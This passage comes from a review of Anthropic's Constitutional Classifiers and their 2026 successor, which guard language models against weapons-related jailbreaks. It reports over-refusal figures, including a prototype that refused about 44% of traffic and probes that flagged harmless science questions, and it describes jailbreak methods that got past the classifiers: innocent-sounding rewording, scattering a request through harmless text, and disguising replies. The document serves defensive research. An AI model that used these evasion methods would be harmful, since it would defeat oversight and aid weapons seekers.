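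On OpenAI's moderation set, the classifier trained with 2,000 labels did best without augmentation and worst with task-specific rewrites. The paper suggests that the classifier was too small to generalise well and that the unlabelled texts weren't varied enough. Tests on WildGuard alone would not have shown this drop in performance.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used augmentation on a much larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the prompt, and another checks the reply token by token and can stop it partway.

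To build the training data, the researchers start with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. It might permit explaining school chemistry and forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes prompts and replies for both kinds of content. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and applying known jailbreaks, alone or in combination. Another model generates more attacks. The data also include a large pool of ordinary harmless texts. The researchers augment the harmless synthetic examples too, so the classifier can't succeed by flagging everything that looks altered.

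A public bounty programme tested a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. They were mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

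This prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so its robustness is weak evidence that a usable system would be robust. The best attacks mostly reworded the questions to sound innocent, or produced very long answers that scored well with the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The labelling problem arises here too, because a mild enough paraphrase of a forbidden question may be permitted.

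A second version used smaller classifiers, many more harmless categories and more kinds of augmentation, and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used transformations absent from the training. The model blocked more than 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. This test of held-out transformations is much larger than those in most academic papers. However, the researchers chose the blocking thresholds using their jailbreak data, which may inflate the result a little, and no human attackers tried to break this version.

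The second version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

Sharma and colleagues also varied how many kinds of transformation the training data included. Classifiers trained on more kinds generally detected more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no significant effect of variety in refusal training. Variety may therefore help classifiers more than chat models, or its effect may appear only with larger and better-controlled data. Before building the classifiers, Anthropic's researchers had fine-tuned the chat model itself on successful attacks, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text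 to code.

Anthropic's 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreaks, but the company later wrote that people found one in a bounty programme for these first classifiers. The two statements may refer to different rounds of testing.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer harmless text, or have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, one cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

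The remedy was a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. Augmenting only the replies further might not have worked, because a well-disguised reply contains too little information for any classifier to judge it without the prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, again with paid attackers. In the table, an attack is "serious" if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Costs are relative to their rebuilt version of the first system.

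| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Same, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version had the lowest rate of serious attacks, but the numbers are too small to rank the systems with confidence. Even at the first system's rate, attackers making 198,000 attempts would find at most one serious attack about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and the models being protected.

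Attackers in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, but one may still exist. No one found one in the two-stage system's bounty programme either, yet expert testers outside that programme later broke the system with considerable effort and automated tools. Those tests deserve more weight because a determined group with such tools is closer to an adaptive attacker than a person working for a bounty is.

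Much of the saving in computation comes from a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the chat model's internal state as it writes. The model has already computed that state, so the probe adds almost no computation. It checks all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the combination detected more than either did alone. The probe's scores also agreed less with the larger classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all had similar training data. An attacker therefore has to find a disguise that evades two different kinds of check at once.

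The 0.05% refusal rate is a substantial achievement, though the paper's main comparison exaggerates it. The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the rebuilt first system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the final version reduced refusals by about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real traffic and includes any correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of that traffic was wrongly refused.

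Those refusals probably aren't spread evenly. If chemistry and biology made up 1% of the traffic and accounted for all the refusals, the system would be refusing one in twenty of those requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier. They suggest training on synthetic examples that show more precisely where the boundary should lie.
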